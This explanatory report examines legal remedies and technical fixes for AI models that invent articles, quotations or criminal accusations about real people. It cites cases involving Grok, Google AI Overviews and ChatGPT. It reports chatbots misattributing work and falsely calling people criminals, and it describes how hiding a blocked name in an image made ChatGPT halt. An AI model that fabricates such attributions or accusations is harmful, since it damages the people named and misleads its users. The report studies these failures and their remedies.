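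A newspaper that prints an opinion piece under a professor's name is therefore liable even if a freelancer deceived it. If the paper publishes the piece only on its website, it probably has a defence until it has some reason to doubt the name. This is odd, since more people may read the online version. A letter from the professor would give the paper a reason to doubt the name, so sending one is useful.

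Newspapers have lost cases like this. According to Press Gazette, the singer Dorothy Squires won damages for false attribution of authorship in 1972 over an invented interview, under an earlier law. Her case suggests that a long invented quotation can count as a work by the supposed speaker, though the one-line slogan attributed to Emily Bell is probably too short to qualify.

*Clark v Associated Newspapers* (1998) concerned a parody. In 1997 the London *Evening Standard* began a weekly column in the style of the politician Alan Clark's published diaries. The heading, "Alan Clark's Secret Election Diary", appeared next to his photograph. A line underneath named the real writer, Peter Bradshaw, in capitals and explained that he was imagining what Clark might have written. Clark sued under section 84 and for passing off, a claim against people who trade on someone else's reputation.

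Mr Justice Lightman asked whether a substantial number of readers had believed, for more than a moment, that Clark was the author. He found that they had, as O'Hanlon reported in *Law report* (1998). He banned the column in that format and ordered an inquiry into how much the *Standard* owed Clark in damages. The paper could keep printing parodies if it made clear enough that Bradshaw wrote them. For passing off, Clark also had to show actual or likely damage to his standing as an author, which section 84 does not require.

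The Independent reported that Lightman said it was no defence that readers would have seen through the column if they had been "more literate, careful, perspicacious, wary or prudent". The Georgia judge in *Walters* took nearly the opposite approach and relied on the warnings that an experienced user had seen. If a British court applied Lightman's reasoning to chatbots, a general warning that AI can make mistakes would be unlikely to protect a developer, since even naming the true author directly under the heading did not protect the *Standard*.

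### Why most invented references fall outside it

Section 84 requires a work, but an invented reference usually has a title and no text. British courts have generally considered titles too short to be literary works, although they have accepted that some newspaper headlines might qualify. So Ben Williamson probably has no claim under section 84 over the invented paper "Education governance and datafication", however many papers cite it.

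The Act defines an attribution in relation to a work as a statement about who wrote that work. The citing papers presumably name their own authors correctly, so he would have difficulty arguing that each one is itself a work containing a false attribution. The Act also covers other material with a false attribution, such as an advertisement, but only in connection with publishing, performing or exhibiting the work, which is impossible when the article does not exist.

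A chatbot might also write an abstract or several pages under a real scholar's name. A court could treat that text as a work, but the scholar would have to show that the developer had communicated it to the public, even though only one user may have seen it. She would also have to show that the developer had reason to believe the attribution was false. This is easier to prove than actual malice, and notifying the developer would help. But the model may write a different text next time, and a complaint about one text gives the developer less reason to doubt the attribution of another.

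The right fits the article published under Diomidis Spinellis's name much better. The text exists, a journal offered it to the public as his work, and the publisher presumably knew that he had not written it. His practical difficulties would be finding the publisher, showing that British law applies and collecting any money a court awarded.

Australia has a right with almost the same name, but under the *Copyright Act 1968*, reproduced in the legal database AustLII, it belongs to the author of the work. The Queensland Law Handbook explains that others owe the author a duty not to put another person's name on the work. The person falsely named has no claim under this provision. The right covers only works in which copyright exists, according to an amending Act in the database of WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property. Australian courts have tied copyright to human authorship, so a text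 that a model wrote alone probably has no author who could sue.

Lisa Burton Crawford therefore could not have used the Australian right over the nonexistent books that Deloitte credited to her. Janina Boughey and Lyria Bennett Moses seem to have a stronger claim, because Deloitte's report apparently turned a real piece they had written with her into a book by her alone. But Deloitte put the wrong credit in its own report, whereas the text on AustLII covers putting a person's name in or on the work itself or a reproduction of it, and dealing with such a copy while knowing that the name is wrong.

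| False attribution | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot cites a nonexistent article | Probably no claim, because there is no work | No claim for the person named |
| A bibliography lists a nonexistent article | Probably no claim, for the same reason | No claim for the person named |
| A bibliography credits a real paper to the wrong people | Probably no claim unless someone also publishes the paper under those names | Probably no claim, because the names are not on the paper itself |
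| A journal publishes an invented article under a real name | Strong claim for the person named | No claim for the person named |

No court is known to have applied either right to a model's output.

### False light and false endorsement in the United States

In many US states a person can sue for false light, a form of invasion of privacy, over a false portrayal that does not damage her reputation. The legal scholar William Prosser traced the idea to Lord Byron, who in 1816 got an English court to stop a publisher from selling inferior poems falsely attributed to him.

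To win a false light claim today, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant publicised the falsehood widely, that a reasonable person would find it highly offensive, and usually that the defendant knew it was false or acted recklessly. One chatbot answer to one user is not wide publicity. Few judges would find it highly offensive to be credited with a competent paper on teenage anxiety, though Robert Berman might persuade one that being credited with evidence against vaccines is. Several states, including New York and Texas, do not recognise the claim.

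The Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, allows a claim for false endorsement when someone uses a person's name in commerce in a way likely to make buyers think she made, approved or sponsored a product. In 1992 the novelist Stephen King used the Act to stop a company from promoting the film *The Lawnmower Man* as "Stephen King's", although he had no part in making it and it had little in common with his story. An author whose name appears on an AI-generated book for sale could make a similar argument. A reference in a student's chat or a journal's bibliography doesn't use the scholar's name to sell anything, so a false endorsement claim would probably fail.

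Authors whose names a model leaves out have even less legal recourse. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the "origin" of goods in the Lanham Act means whoever produced the physical goods, not whoever came up with the ideas in them.

### German rulings against xAI and Google

German courts have gone further than American ones in holding companies responsible for what their models write. They apply a general right of personality, which they developed from the constitution and which also protects companies and associations in a weaker form. A claimant can get an order against repetition without proving fault, so public figures seeking one do not have to show actual malice, their main obstacle in the United States.

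In August 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answered a user on X with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state money. It falsely included the campaign group Campact and cited the news programme *Tagesschau* and parliamentary reports as sources. On 23 September, the Hamburg Regional Court ordered xAI not to repeat the claim about Campact or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG Hamburg, 2025).

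The court held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on the Grok account. It also rejected the idea that readers discount whatever an AI model generates. Grok's output described its answers as based on facts, which in the court's view made readers give them more weight. The order is a weak precedent because the court issued it without a hearing and xAI offered no evidence that the claim was true.

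Google did contest a case in Munich. On 20 January 2026, someone searched for the name of a publishing business together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and contained the false claim that the business lured customers into unwanted subscriptions. It had mixed up the publisher with unrelated companies. The first source it listed, a law firm's warning about one of those companies, did not mention the publisher.

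The publisher and its subsidiary had trouble reaching anyone who would deal with the error. Their lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February, and Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address. They sent the complaint again through Google's online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar answer, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The overview later changed and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with one of the other companies.

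On 28 May, LG München I (2026), one of the city's two regional courts, ruled mostly for the publishers. Google had argued that it only displayed other people's information and should have to act only after learning of an obvious violation, as German courts had decided for ordinary search results. The court gave several reasons for treating an AI Overview differently:

- The overview summarised and evaluated what it found in its own words, with its own headings and advice.
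- It contained claims that none of the linked pages made.
- Google controls the algorithm and can compare an answer with the pages behind it, without having to contact their owners.
- People can use the internet without AI Overviews, whereas they could hardly find anything without search results.
- If Google were not responsible, the people affected might have nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked pages had never made the accusation.

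Someone accused on the basis of an invented article would have the same problem. The court also held that Google could not rely on the EU's liability protection for companies that host other people's content. US courts have not yet decided the corresponding question under Section 230.

Google argued that users know they have to check AI answers and can do so through the links. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects the impression. It also noted that the overview contained no warning that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would lose much of its value if everyone had to check every link.

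The court stopped short of deciding that Google is responsible before anyone complains. It thought there might be a case for requiring Google to check an answer only after a notice, but the publishers had already given one. In the court's view, Google must check an answer after a notice even if the violation is not obvious. The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that this point may matter more to search companies than whose statement the answer is. That seems right, because Google would have to investigate specific complaints instead of waiting for proof of an obvious violation.

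The publishers won on most of the accusations. The court considered these harmful enough that Google had to show they were true, and anonymous customer reviews did not do so. The publishers lost on the claim that they worked with a debt collection agency. The court did not consider that claim damaging, so they had to show it was false, and their sworn statement did not mention it. A scholar falsely credited with a respectable article would probably also have to show that the claim was false, though she could swear that she had not written the article.

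The court ordered Google not to repeat the listed claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, and did not limit the order to Germany. The overview had changed, but this did not prevent the order because Google had not given a binding promise and could not guarantee that the old claims would not return. The court awarded no damages because the publishers had asked only for an interim order.

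In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026), Vetrugno calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. Google told The Decoder that its overviews are meant to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). That is a poor answer here, because the connection to the other companies did not appear on any of the linked pages. Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026), and no higher court is known to have ruled on the case.

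Four days later, a Berlin court took a different view, finding in a trademark and unfair competition dispute that users understand AI summaries as compilations from other websites and not as Google's own commercial communication. Grünecker thinks this better reflects how AI search works. The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Berlin case was about advertising rules and not a false accusation. The Berlin court's reasoning is least convincing when a summary contains something that appears on none of the websites.

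The German right of personality covers more than reputation when the claimant is a human being, although neither the Hamburg nor the Munich case involved an invented quotation or article. In 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld compensation for Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, over an invented interview. In 1980 it sided with the novelist Heinrich Böll, whom a television commentator had misquoted, and held that freedom of expression does not protect a false quotation. It added that anyone interpreting an ambiguous remark must make clear that they are giving an interpretation. US law under *Masson* is more lenient, because the test is whether the change materially alters the meaning.

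A scholar could argue from these cases that an invented article falsely attributes words to her, even if the words are sensible. If a court accepted that and, like the Munich court, treated the developer as the speaker, she could get an order against the developer without proving harm to her reputation. This argument is untested, and it may be weaker for a bare title, which contains far fewer invented words than an interview.

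### Ashley MacIsaac's claim in Canada

An AI Overview wrongly described Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Nova Scotia, as a convicted sex offender. He learned of it in December 2025, when the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, confronted him with the overview and cancelled his concert. Narcity's *Alleged defamation* reports that the First Nation later apologised publicly. MacIsaac has said the information came from articles about another man with the same surname.

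He sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for C$1.5 million. On paper, his claim avoided two of the main weaknesses in *Walters*, because someone had acted on the statement and he had lost work. Canadian law also favors plaintiffs more than US law does. Plaintiffs do not have to prove actual malice. Once they prove that the defendant published defamatory words about them, courts presume that the words are false and caused damage.

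According to The Canadian Press' *Alleged defamation* (2026), MacIsaac also argued that Google was liable for the overview's "defective design" because the company knew or should have known that the tool could return false information. That argument could have led a court to consider how Google builds the tool as well as the overview's statements about him.

MacIsaac ended the suit with a notice of discontinuance on 29 July (105.9 The Region, 2026), so no court will decide either point in this case. The withdrawal is not evidence that the claim was weak, because people withdraw suits for many reasons, including settlement and cost.

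### Data protection and the right to correct a model

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects only human beings, so the Munich publishers could not use it. It may suit a scholar better than defamation law, because it covers personal data, which means any information relating to an identifiable person, including false information. A false statement that she wrote an article is therefore personal data, whether or not it flatters her.

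Under the regulation, a company that decides how to use personal data must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for their purpose. The person concerned can demand that the company correct inaccurate data or, on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing, erase data. The right to erasure has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. The company normally has a month to respond, and the person can then complain to a regulator without hiring a lawyer.

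The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint under these rules against OpenAI in April 2024, on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI refused to correct the date, saying this was technically impossible. It could block answers to certain prompts, such as the person's name, but that would also suppress true information about him.

In March 2025, noyb filed a second complaint in Norway, which also applies the GDPR. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it falsely described him as a convicted murderer. The answer also correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. Those details made the answer more dangerous, because a neighbour who recognised them might have believed the rest.

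By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer gave that answer about Holmen. OpenAI pointed out that the complaint concerned an older version. But noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model. It asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output, adjust the model and pay a fine.

The two sides disagree partly about what there is to correct. A language model has no field for a date of birth that someone can change, as an ordinary database does, and there may never have been a record stating that Holmen had committed a crime. A defender of OpenAI could argue that nobody can correct a record that does not exist, and that the company has done what is reasonable once the answer stops appearing. A supporter of noyb could respond that a company should not escape a legal duty by choosing a technology that makes compliance difficult.

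The harm to Holmen depends mostly on whether anyone can still get the false answer. A filter or web search that reliably prevents it removes most of the harm, even if the model's parameters stay the same. But these safeguards may fail when a user rewords the question or turns search off. James Keene says a false statement about him reappeared on Google a year after he reported it. A regulator could avoid much of the theoretical dispute by treating each false answer as inaccurate data and asking what the developer did to prevent another.

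In a May 2024 report on ChatGPT, a joint task force of European data protection regulators said that warning users about unreliable output is helpful but not enough to meet the accuracy requirement. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, said that whether a model itself contains personal data depends on the case. Neither document explains how a developer should correct a particular falsehood.

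The Austrian regulator passed the first noyb complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base, and in March 2025 the Irish regulator said it was still handling the complaint. No final decision on either complaint is known, so it remains unclear what rectification means for a language model.

Invented references are also hard to correct. A wrong birth date from ChatGPT can be replaced with the right one, but the only way to correct a reference to an article that does not exist is to stop citing it. The model may then credit the same scholar with a different invented article, and she would have to complain again. A useful order would have to cover any invented work under her name, which is much harder to comply with or check than an order about one article.

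The GDPR might help more with citation databases, which do hold records that someone can delete. In 2022 the EU's highest court held that Google must remove a link from the results for a person's name if that person provides enough evidence that the linked information is manifestly inaccurate, even if they have not first won a case against the website. By analogy, Williamson could ask Google to stop showing the stub under his name, if EU law or its close British equivalent applies. Google could reply that the stub accurately records what other papers cite, but Williamson's argument seems stronger because most readers take an entry with an author and a title to mean that the author wrote the work.

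Journals and newspapers have more protection than databases because the regulation requires countries to make exemptions for journalism and academic expression where needed.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, and a claimant has to prove that a defect caused damage, but not that anyone was at fault. The directive does not cover loss of reputation, so someone in MacIsaac's position could not use it to claim for that harm.

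The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive limits compensation to death, personal injury (including medically recognised damage to psychological health), damage to certain property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Under its preamble, pure economic loss and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves. A musician who loses a concert or a scholar who loses a grant would therefore have to rely on other laws.

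Someone in Holmen's position might qualify if a false accusation made him ill and a doctor confirmed it. He would still face an argument about whether the fault lay in the product or only in the information it supplied. The preamble distinguishes software from information and does not regard information as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court held under the old directive that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A developer would surely cite that case, and the claimant could answer that a language model generates the false statement itself, whereas a newspaper only carries its text.

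## What developers can do to prevent and correct false attributions

European regulators expect developers to keep personal data accurate but have not explained how to correct a particular falsehood. Developers can prevent false attributions or respond to them in several ways, but prevention matters most to people like Guillaume Cabanac, who never see the answer that names them and learn of it only after someone has published it.

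### Training a model to decline

A model can avoid a false attribution by answering "I don't know of a paper on that". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to encourage this kind of answer. In a common kind of training, a program marks a model's answers as right or wrong, and the model learns to produce more of whatever earns a reward. The researchers added a reward for "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

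The size of the reward matters because a model that declines more often also withholds some correct answers. Suppose users ask for 100 references. The model has a 90% chance of getting each of 50 references right, a 50% chance for each of another 30, and a 10% chance for each of the last 20. On average, the results would be:

| When the model answers | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
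| Always | 62 | 38 | 0 |
| When it is at least 50% likely to be right | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| When it is at least 90% likely to be right | 45 | 5 | 50 |

Declining the 20 hardest requests is clearly worthwhile because it prevents 18 wrong references and loses only two correct ones. Declining the next 30 prevents 15 wrong references but loses 15 correct ones. Scholars at risk of false credit would probably still accept that trade, but many users would not, and the developer earns its money from the users.

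The table assumes that the model can estimate its chances accurately. Real models do this imperfectly, and a familiar name can make one answer when it should decline, as Anthropic's researchers found with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Training may also give developers less control than the table suggests. According to *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), each trained model has one fixed answer rate, and models trained with different incentives tend to end up with similar rates. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that developers can control the trade-off directly through the reward for "I don't know".

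The paper's alternative is to train the model in the ordinary way and add a separate program that estimates how likely each answer is to be right. The developer can then choose the threshold, and could set a stricter one for references and statements about people than for recipes. The paper also compares two models, with hallucination rates of 0.05% and 8%. The second is more accurate, at 72%, so a company could make either model look better by publishing only the hallucination rates or only the accuracy scores.

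The easiest option is to instruct a model to decline questions it cannot answer. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), this instruction stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from answering any question they should have declined, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. Both models are now old, and the test concerned missing evidence, which is probably easier for a model to detect than a faulty memory of who wrote a paper.

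### Letting the model output only an identifier

Declining reduces the number of invented references, whereas a research tool can make them almost impossible by never letting the model write one. Tay illustrates the method with a question about the oldest public branch library in Singapore:

1. The tool searches a database in which every passage has its own identifier. One of the passages it finds places the first branch library in Queenstown.
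2. The model answers "Queenstown" and adds only that passage's identifier.
3. An ordinary program checks that the identifier belongs to a passage the search returned.
4. The program replaces the identifier with the full reference from the database.

If the model makes up an identifier, the third step catches it. The model cannot invent the author or title, because the program copies both from the database. Tay cites a 2023 thesis that found that even early research tools that search scholarly databases, such as Elicit and Scopus AI, did not fabricate references.

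But the program checks only the identifier, not the claim it is attached to. Suppose a search returned Robert Berman's real study of thimerosal, and the model wrote that vaccine doses had caused autism-like behaviour in mice. The identifier and reference would both be correct, but Berman would appear to support a claim that his study contradicts. Other software can estimate whether a claim follows from the passage cited for it, but Tay says none of these methods is foolproof. The model could also write "Berman has argued" without attaching an identifier.

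The method also depends on a curated database, so a chatbot that searches the open web can't easily use it. Developers can connect a chatbot directly to a source such as PubMed, which Tay considers safer than web search for this purpose. This narrows coverage, because the chatbot can no longer cite a book or report that the database lacks. And if the database contains fake papers, such as the Zenodo records with invented authors, the program will produce references that match those fake records exactly.

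### Looking up finished references

A developer can also let the model write references freely, then look each one up before the user sees it, much as some publishers now screen submissions. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a related method on their 931 real papers. Their tool, clibib, takes a DOI or another identifier and fetches the record the publisher deposited, using Crossref, PubMed and other databases.

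In the main test, each model first wrote a reference using web search. A program then fetched the official record. If the titles were similar enough, the model received both versions and had to replace its own details with the official ones. The share of correct details rose from 83.6% to 91.5%, and the share of fully correct references rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The revision made only 0.8% of the previously correct details wrong.

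Rao and Callison-Burch also let GPT-5 and Claude call the tool, clibib, while searching. This raised the share of correct details only from 80.9% to 85.3% and introduced errors into 4.8% of those that had been right. The researchers conclude that it is better to separate searching from revising. That is plausible, but in the main test each paper was looked up using the web address or DOI from the study's own data, whereas GPT-5 and Claude had to find these themselves, as a real chatbot would. The researchers had also used clibib to compile much of the answer key, which probably inflates the tool's measured accuracy.

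The results are less informative about authors' names than about other details. When GPT-5 and Claude called the tool, accuracy rose by 19.1 percentage points for issue numbers but by only 0.4 points for authors. The main scoring counted the authors as correct if the first author's surname matched, and the request already included that name. When the researchers required every surname to match, the models' accuracy without the tool fell from 90.7% to 79.6%.

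That stricter rule failed 310 references that had passed the looser one. About a third of these only left out co-authors, and 27% differed only in how they wrote the names. The other 40%, about 124 references, added people who had not written the paper or listed largely different authors. That is more than 4% of all the references the models wrote, even though the models could search the web and were given the title and first author. Looking up the official record should fix many of these, since it normally lists all the authors.

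An invented reference needs different treatment. When clibib finds no record, the model keeps its original version. That makes sense in a test made up of real papers, but it would leave the false attribution in place if the paper were invented, so a chatbot would have to remove the reference or warn the user. Removal would also lose some real references. When GPT-5 and Claude used the tool, 11.1% of lookups found nothing, rising to 14.7% for recent papers and 18.2% for papers on AI. But the models could try more than once, and only 2.1% of references ended up with no record. Removing a reference only after several failed lookups might therefore lose few real ones, although a search by title can also return the wrong record.

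Stand-alone checkers like those Badalova and Mayr tested raise more false alarms, partly because they often have to extract references from a PDF and sometimes misread them. A developer can avoid this misreading by having its model output the title, authors and year separately.

Automated citation checks can run quickly enough to be practical. *CheckIfExist* (2026) describes a checker that returns results within seconds from Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) presents one that needs only seconds on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection. Coverage is a bigger problem, because Crossref and PubMed would be little help with an invented court decision like the one in *Mata*, which a developer would have to look up in a legal database.

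### Checking quotations against the source

A program could also check quotations by searching for the quoted words in the source, ignoring small differences in spacing and punctuation. If it found no match, it could remove the quotation marks and tell the user that the words are a paraphrase. In a stricter design, the model would identify where a passage starts and ends in the source, and the program would copy the words.

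Either design could have caught many of the false quotations in Peter Vandermeersch's newsletter, because NRC found them by checking the sources he had named. To check Pierre Poilievre's speech, the program would have needed a transcript of the video. If Scott Shambaugh's blog blocked the tool, the program could not have checked his words. The safe rule is therefore to print no quotation marks when the program can't read the source.

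A match shows only that the words appear on the page the program searched, which may not be where they were first published. Columbia Journalism Review described a test in which more than a third of ChatGPT's answers had incorrect citations, including one that credited an Orlando Sentinel article to *Time*. When publishers block ChatGPT from their sites, it sometimes finds copies elsewhere. A quotation from one of these copies could pass the check and still be credited to the wrong author or outlet.

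The check would also reject some genuine quotations. Meredith Broussard did say the words that Steven Rosenbaum quoted, but she said them in a radio interview, so a search of the book he credited would have found nothing. The failed search would still have been useful, because it would have shown that the source was wrong. There seem to be no published figures on how many invented quotations such checks stop, so the main argument for them is that they are simple.

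### Blocking a name

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that it stopped whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". They soon found other names that did the same, including Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain (a Harvard law professor) and Brian Hood (an Australian mayor). Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) explains that a filter outside the model checked its output and ended the conversation with an error message when one of these names appeared.

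Hood's name was probably the first that OpenAI blocked. He threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT generated a false claim that he had committed a crime in a bribery affair, when he had in fact been the whistleblower. He gave OpenAI 28 days, and within that time it agreed to filter out the false statements. OpenAI also blocked Guido Scorza's name, apparently because he had asked it to delete his data, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*. But Zittrain said he had never asked for a block, and ChatGPT handled Mark Walters's name normally even though he was suing OpenAI at the time.

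A name filter is easy to add and works however the user words the question, as long as the name is spelled as expected. OpenAI's filter did not cover products that other developers built on its models, so those products could presumably still repeat a false statement about Turley.

The filter also affected everyone who shared a blocked name. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. OpenAI removed the block on that name within days and said a tool had flagged it by mistake. The New York Times' *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?* describes a David Mayer who was a theatre professor in Manchester and died in 2023. A Chechen rebel had once used the name as an alias, and a terrorism watch list had then disrupted the professor's travel, payments and letters for years. OpenAI would not say whether the block was related to him.

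Other people could exploit the filter too. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside hid "David Mayer" in faint letters in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture. Ars Technica pointed out that a website could use a blocked name in the same way to keep ChatGPT from reading its pages.

Blocking a scholar's name prevents true attributions along with false ones. A student asking for Turley's real articles would have got an error message, and so would someone checking whether the false accusation against him was true. Turley complained that academics could be falsely named and then "effectively erased", and said that OpenAI had never contacted him. A block may be defensible for a few days while a company deals with a dangerous accusation, but it is a poor permanent remedy.

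### Filtering a statement or changing the model

A narrower filter would block only the false statement. In Hood's case, a simple filter could have blocked answers containing both his name and the word "bribery", but it would also have blocked true accounts of how he exposed the affair. To tell true statements from false ones, the filter has to assess what a sentence means. A second language model could do this, but it would also make mistakes.

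Invented references are harder to filter, because the next one may have a different title. The developer could instead check any work credited to a scholar against a list of her publications, such as her ORCID record. This would catch invented titles that nobody has complained about yet. It would also block any of her real work missing from the list, so the developer would have to keep the list up to date.

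When a falsehood comes from the web, the developer can filter the source. OpenAI says its staff may act on reports to stop ChatGPT from relying on unreliable sources. This could work well for a single website with fake experts. It would help Ben Williamson less, because well over a hundred publications cite a nonexistent article attributed to him, and some of them may be otherwise reliable.

Developers can also use model editing, which alters a small part of the model's parameters so that it completes a particular statement differently. An edit may fail when a user rewords the question, or may change the model's answers about related facts. Model editing is better suited to correcting a wrong date of birth than an invented article, because the model probably never stored the article as a fact.

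The developer could train the model further to decline or search when someone asks about the complainant's work. noyb has asked for something similar in Arve Hjalmar Holmen's case. Doing this for every complainant would be expensive, and the developer would have to test each new model for the same falsehood. Outsiders can't easily tell what the developer has changed. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* notes that users have no way of knowing whether OpenAI has permanently deleted the false data.

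Developers can also remove a person's data from future training. In a complaint that the Irish Data Protection Commission (2026) treated as settled, an AI company promised to filter a person's verified data out of future training. This helps with private information that the model has memorised, but not with an accusation that was never in the training data. It could even make false attributions more likely. Niimi found that GPT-4.1 recalled heavily cited papers best, so a model trained on less of a scholar's real work may have more gaps to fill. But the model might also be more likely to decline to answer if it no longer recognises the name.

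### Withdrawing a product

The most drastic response is to withdraw the model. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained, but kept it available to developers through an API, Android Authority reported. Casual users could no longer easily ask Gemma about people, but any company that built a question-answering product on it could still get the same false answer.

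Withdrawing a model makes more sense when it has few ordinary users. Withdrawing ChatGPT or Google's search summaries would take a service away from millions of people because of errors about a few. A company could instead switch off only the risky function, such as answering questions about a person's criminal record without a source that supports the answer.

### What a person can request

OpenAI has the most detailed published procedure. Its *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains that anyone, with or without an account, can ask OpenAI to keep inaccurate information about them out of ChatGPT's answers. They have to explain what is wrong, prove their identity and link to the conversations in question.

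Most victims of false attribution would have trouble providing a link to the conversation. Cabanac had only a dental paper with a false reference in it. He could have linked to the conversation that produced the reference only if the paper's authors had saved it and agreed to share it. Otherwise he would have had to get ChatGPT to repeat the mistake.

OpenAI weighs each request against interests such as freedom of expression. It is more likely to treat information about someone's professional activities as relevant, which could weaken a scholar's request, but clear inaccuracy strengthens it. OpenAI says it cannot investigate disputed facts independently and relies on the evidence submitted with the request. That is understandable when two people disagree about what happened at a meeting, but an employee could usually check whether a journal article exists in minutes by opening the journal's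 table of contents.

The procedure is mainly for removing information, not correcting it. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) mentions correction, but says the company will consider requests in light of the law and its models' "technical capabilities". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported in 2025 that OpenAI had typically offered to block answers instead of correcting them.

Google tells people that certain privacy laws, including the GDPR, may entitle them to have inaccurate data in Gemini's answers corrected. According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), they can request a correction through Google's help centre or by choosing "Report legal issue" under the answer. The second route is quick for a user who has the false answer on screen, but of little use to someone who has only heard about it.

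Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* asks people to send correction requests by email. The company promises "a reasonable effort" but warns that the complexity of its models may make a correction impossible. This warning is more candid than a promise to correct everything, though it leaves complainants unsure whether the error will be fixed. They may be able to appeal a refusal. The lawsuits against Microsoft and xAI provide little information about how either company handles complaints outside court.

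Most evidence on response times comes from disputes, so it may overrepresent complaints that went badly. Hood got an agreement within 28 days. The Munich publishers found a similar answer still online eight days after they first complained to Google. OpenAI's removal page sets no deadline for a decision, although European law normally allows a month. Complaints to regulators can take far longer. According to noyb's page on the Holmen case, its complaint was still pending a year and eight months after filing.

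There is even less evidence on how often a falsehood returns after a complaint. James Keene says one returned after more than a year. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* reports that Robby Starbuck alleges Google's false statements about him grew worse despite his repeated complaints. Both men are suing Google, and people whose complaints succeeded had less reason to go public, so these two cases may not be typical. A developer could measure recurrence by saving the question that led to each upheld complaint and asking it of every new model, in several wordings and with web search both on and off.

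## What developers owe the people named

Even if a developer can prevent or correct a false attribution, it may not have a duty to the person named to do so. Legal scholars have debated this since 2023, mostly in terms of US tort law, which covers harm that people do to each other outside a contract. They have mainly considered false accusations. A moral duty can go further than a legal one, and might also cover false credit.

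In a US negligence case, a plaintiff must first show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, or she loses even if she can prove that carelessness harmed her. The law professor Jane Bambauer explains this rule in the introduction to her essay "Negligent AI Speech" in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law*. Bambauer writes about physical injuries. According to the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' *Negligent AI Speech*, she expects the duty to depend mainly on how courts see the relationship between the chatbot and its user. The duty might match a doctor's duty to a patient if the chatbot specialises in medicine, but would be very small if the chatbot resembles a book. Bambauer suggests that courts start by treating AI output like search results or mass media.

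The person named has no relationship with the chatbot, has agreed to no terms of use and gets nothing from the answer. A developer can still owe her care, just as drivers owe care to pedestrians they have never met. According to Margot Kaminski's review for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss each other's work, Bambauer considers another comparison that favors the person named more. Courts could treat developers like the parents of "wandering precocious children", who may be liable for poor supervision. They would then look at what a developer does to find and fix recurring harms. Unlike a publisher that has already sold a book, a developer can change its model's answers every day.

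### Care in design

The argument for a duty of care in design has four premises:

1. The developer decides how to train the model and which checks to run on its answers.
2. It knows that some answers will falsely credit or accuse real people, though not which people.
3. The people named can't protect themselves, because they take no part in the conversation.
4. Some precautions cost little compared with the harm they prevent.

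If all four are true, the developer owes the people named at least those cheap precautions.

Volokh proposes several precautions in The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*. A developer could check that quotations exist, or have the model stop using quotation marks if checking is impractical. It could also have the model recheck any answer that seems to accuse someone of misconduct. In one of Volokh's tests, ChatGPT falsely linked a law professor to misconduct and withdrew the claim as soon as Volokh asked for details, which most users would not have done. Volokh also noticed that OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4 discussed many kinds of harmful output but never mentioned libel, defamation or reputation. A developer should consider the risk even if it then rejects a precaution.

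Another law professor, Nina Brown, would treat a chatbot as a product and consider it defective if its design makes defamatory statements likely. Her examples include training on data full of falsehoods and failing to test the model. Kaminski finds this promising but doubts it would survive the Supreme Court, which has recently put more weight on what speakers knew or intended.

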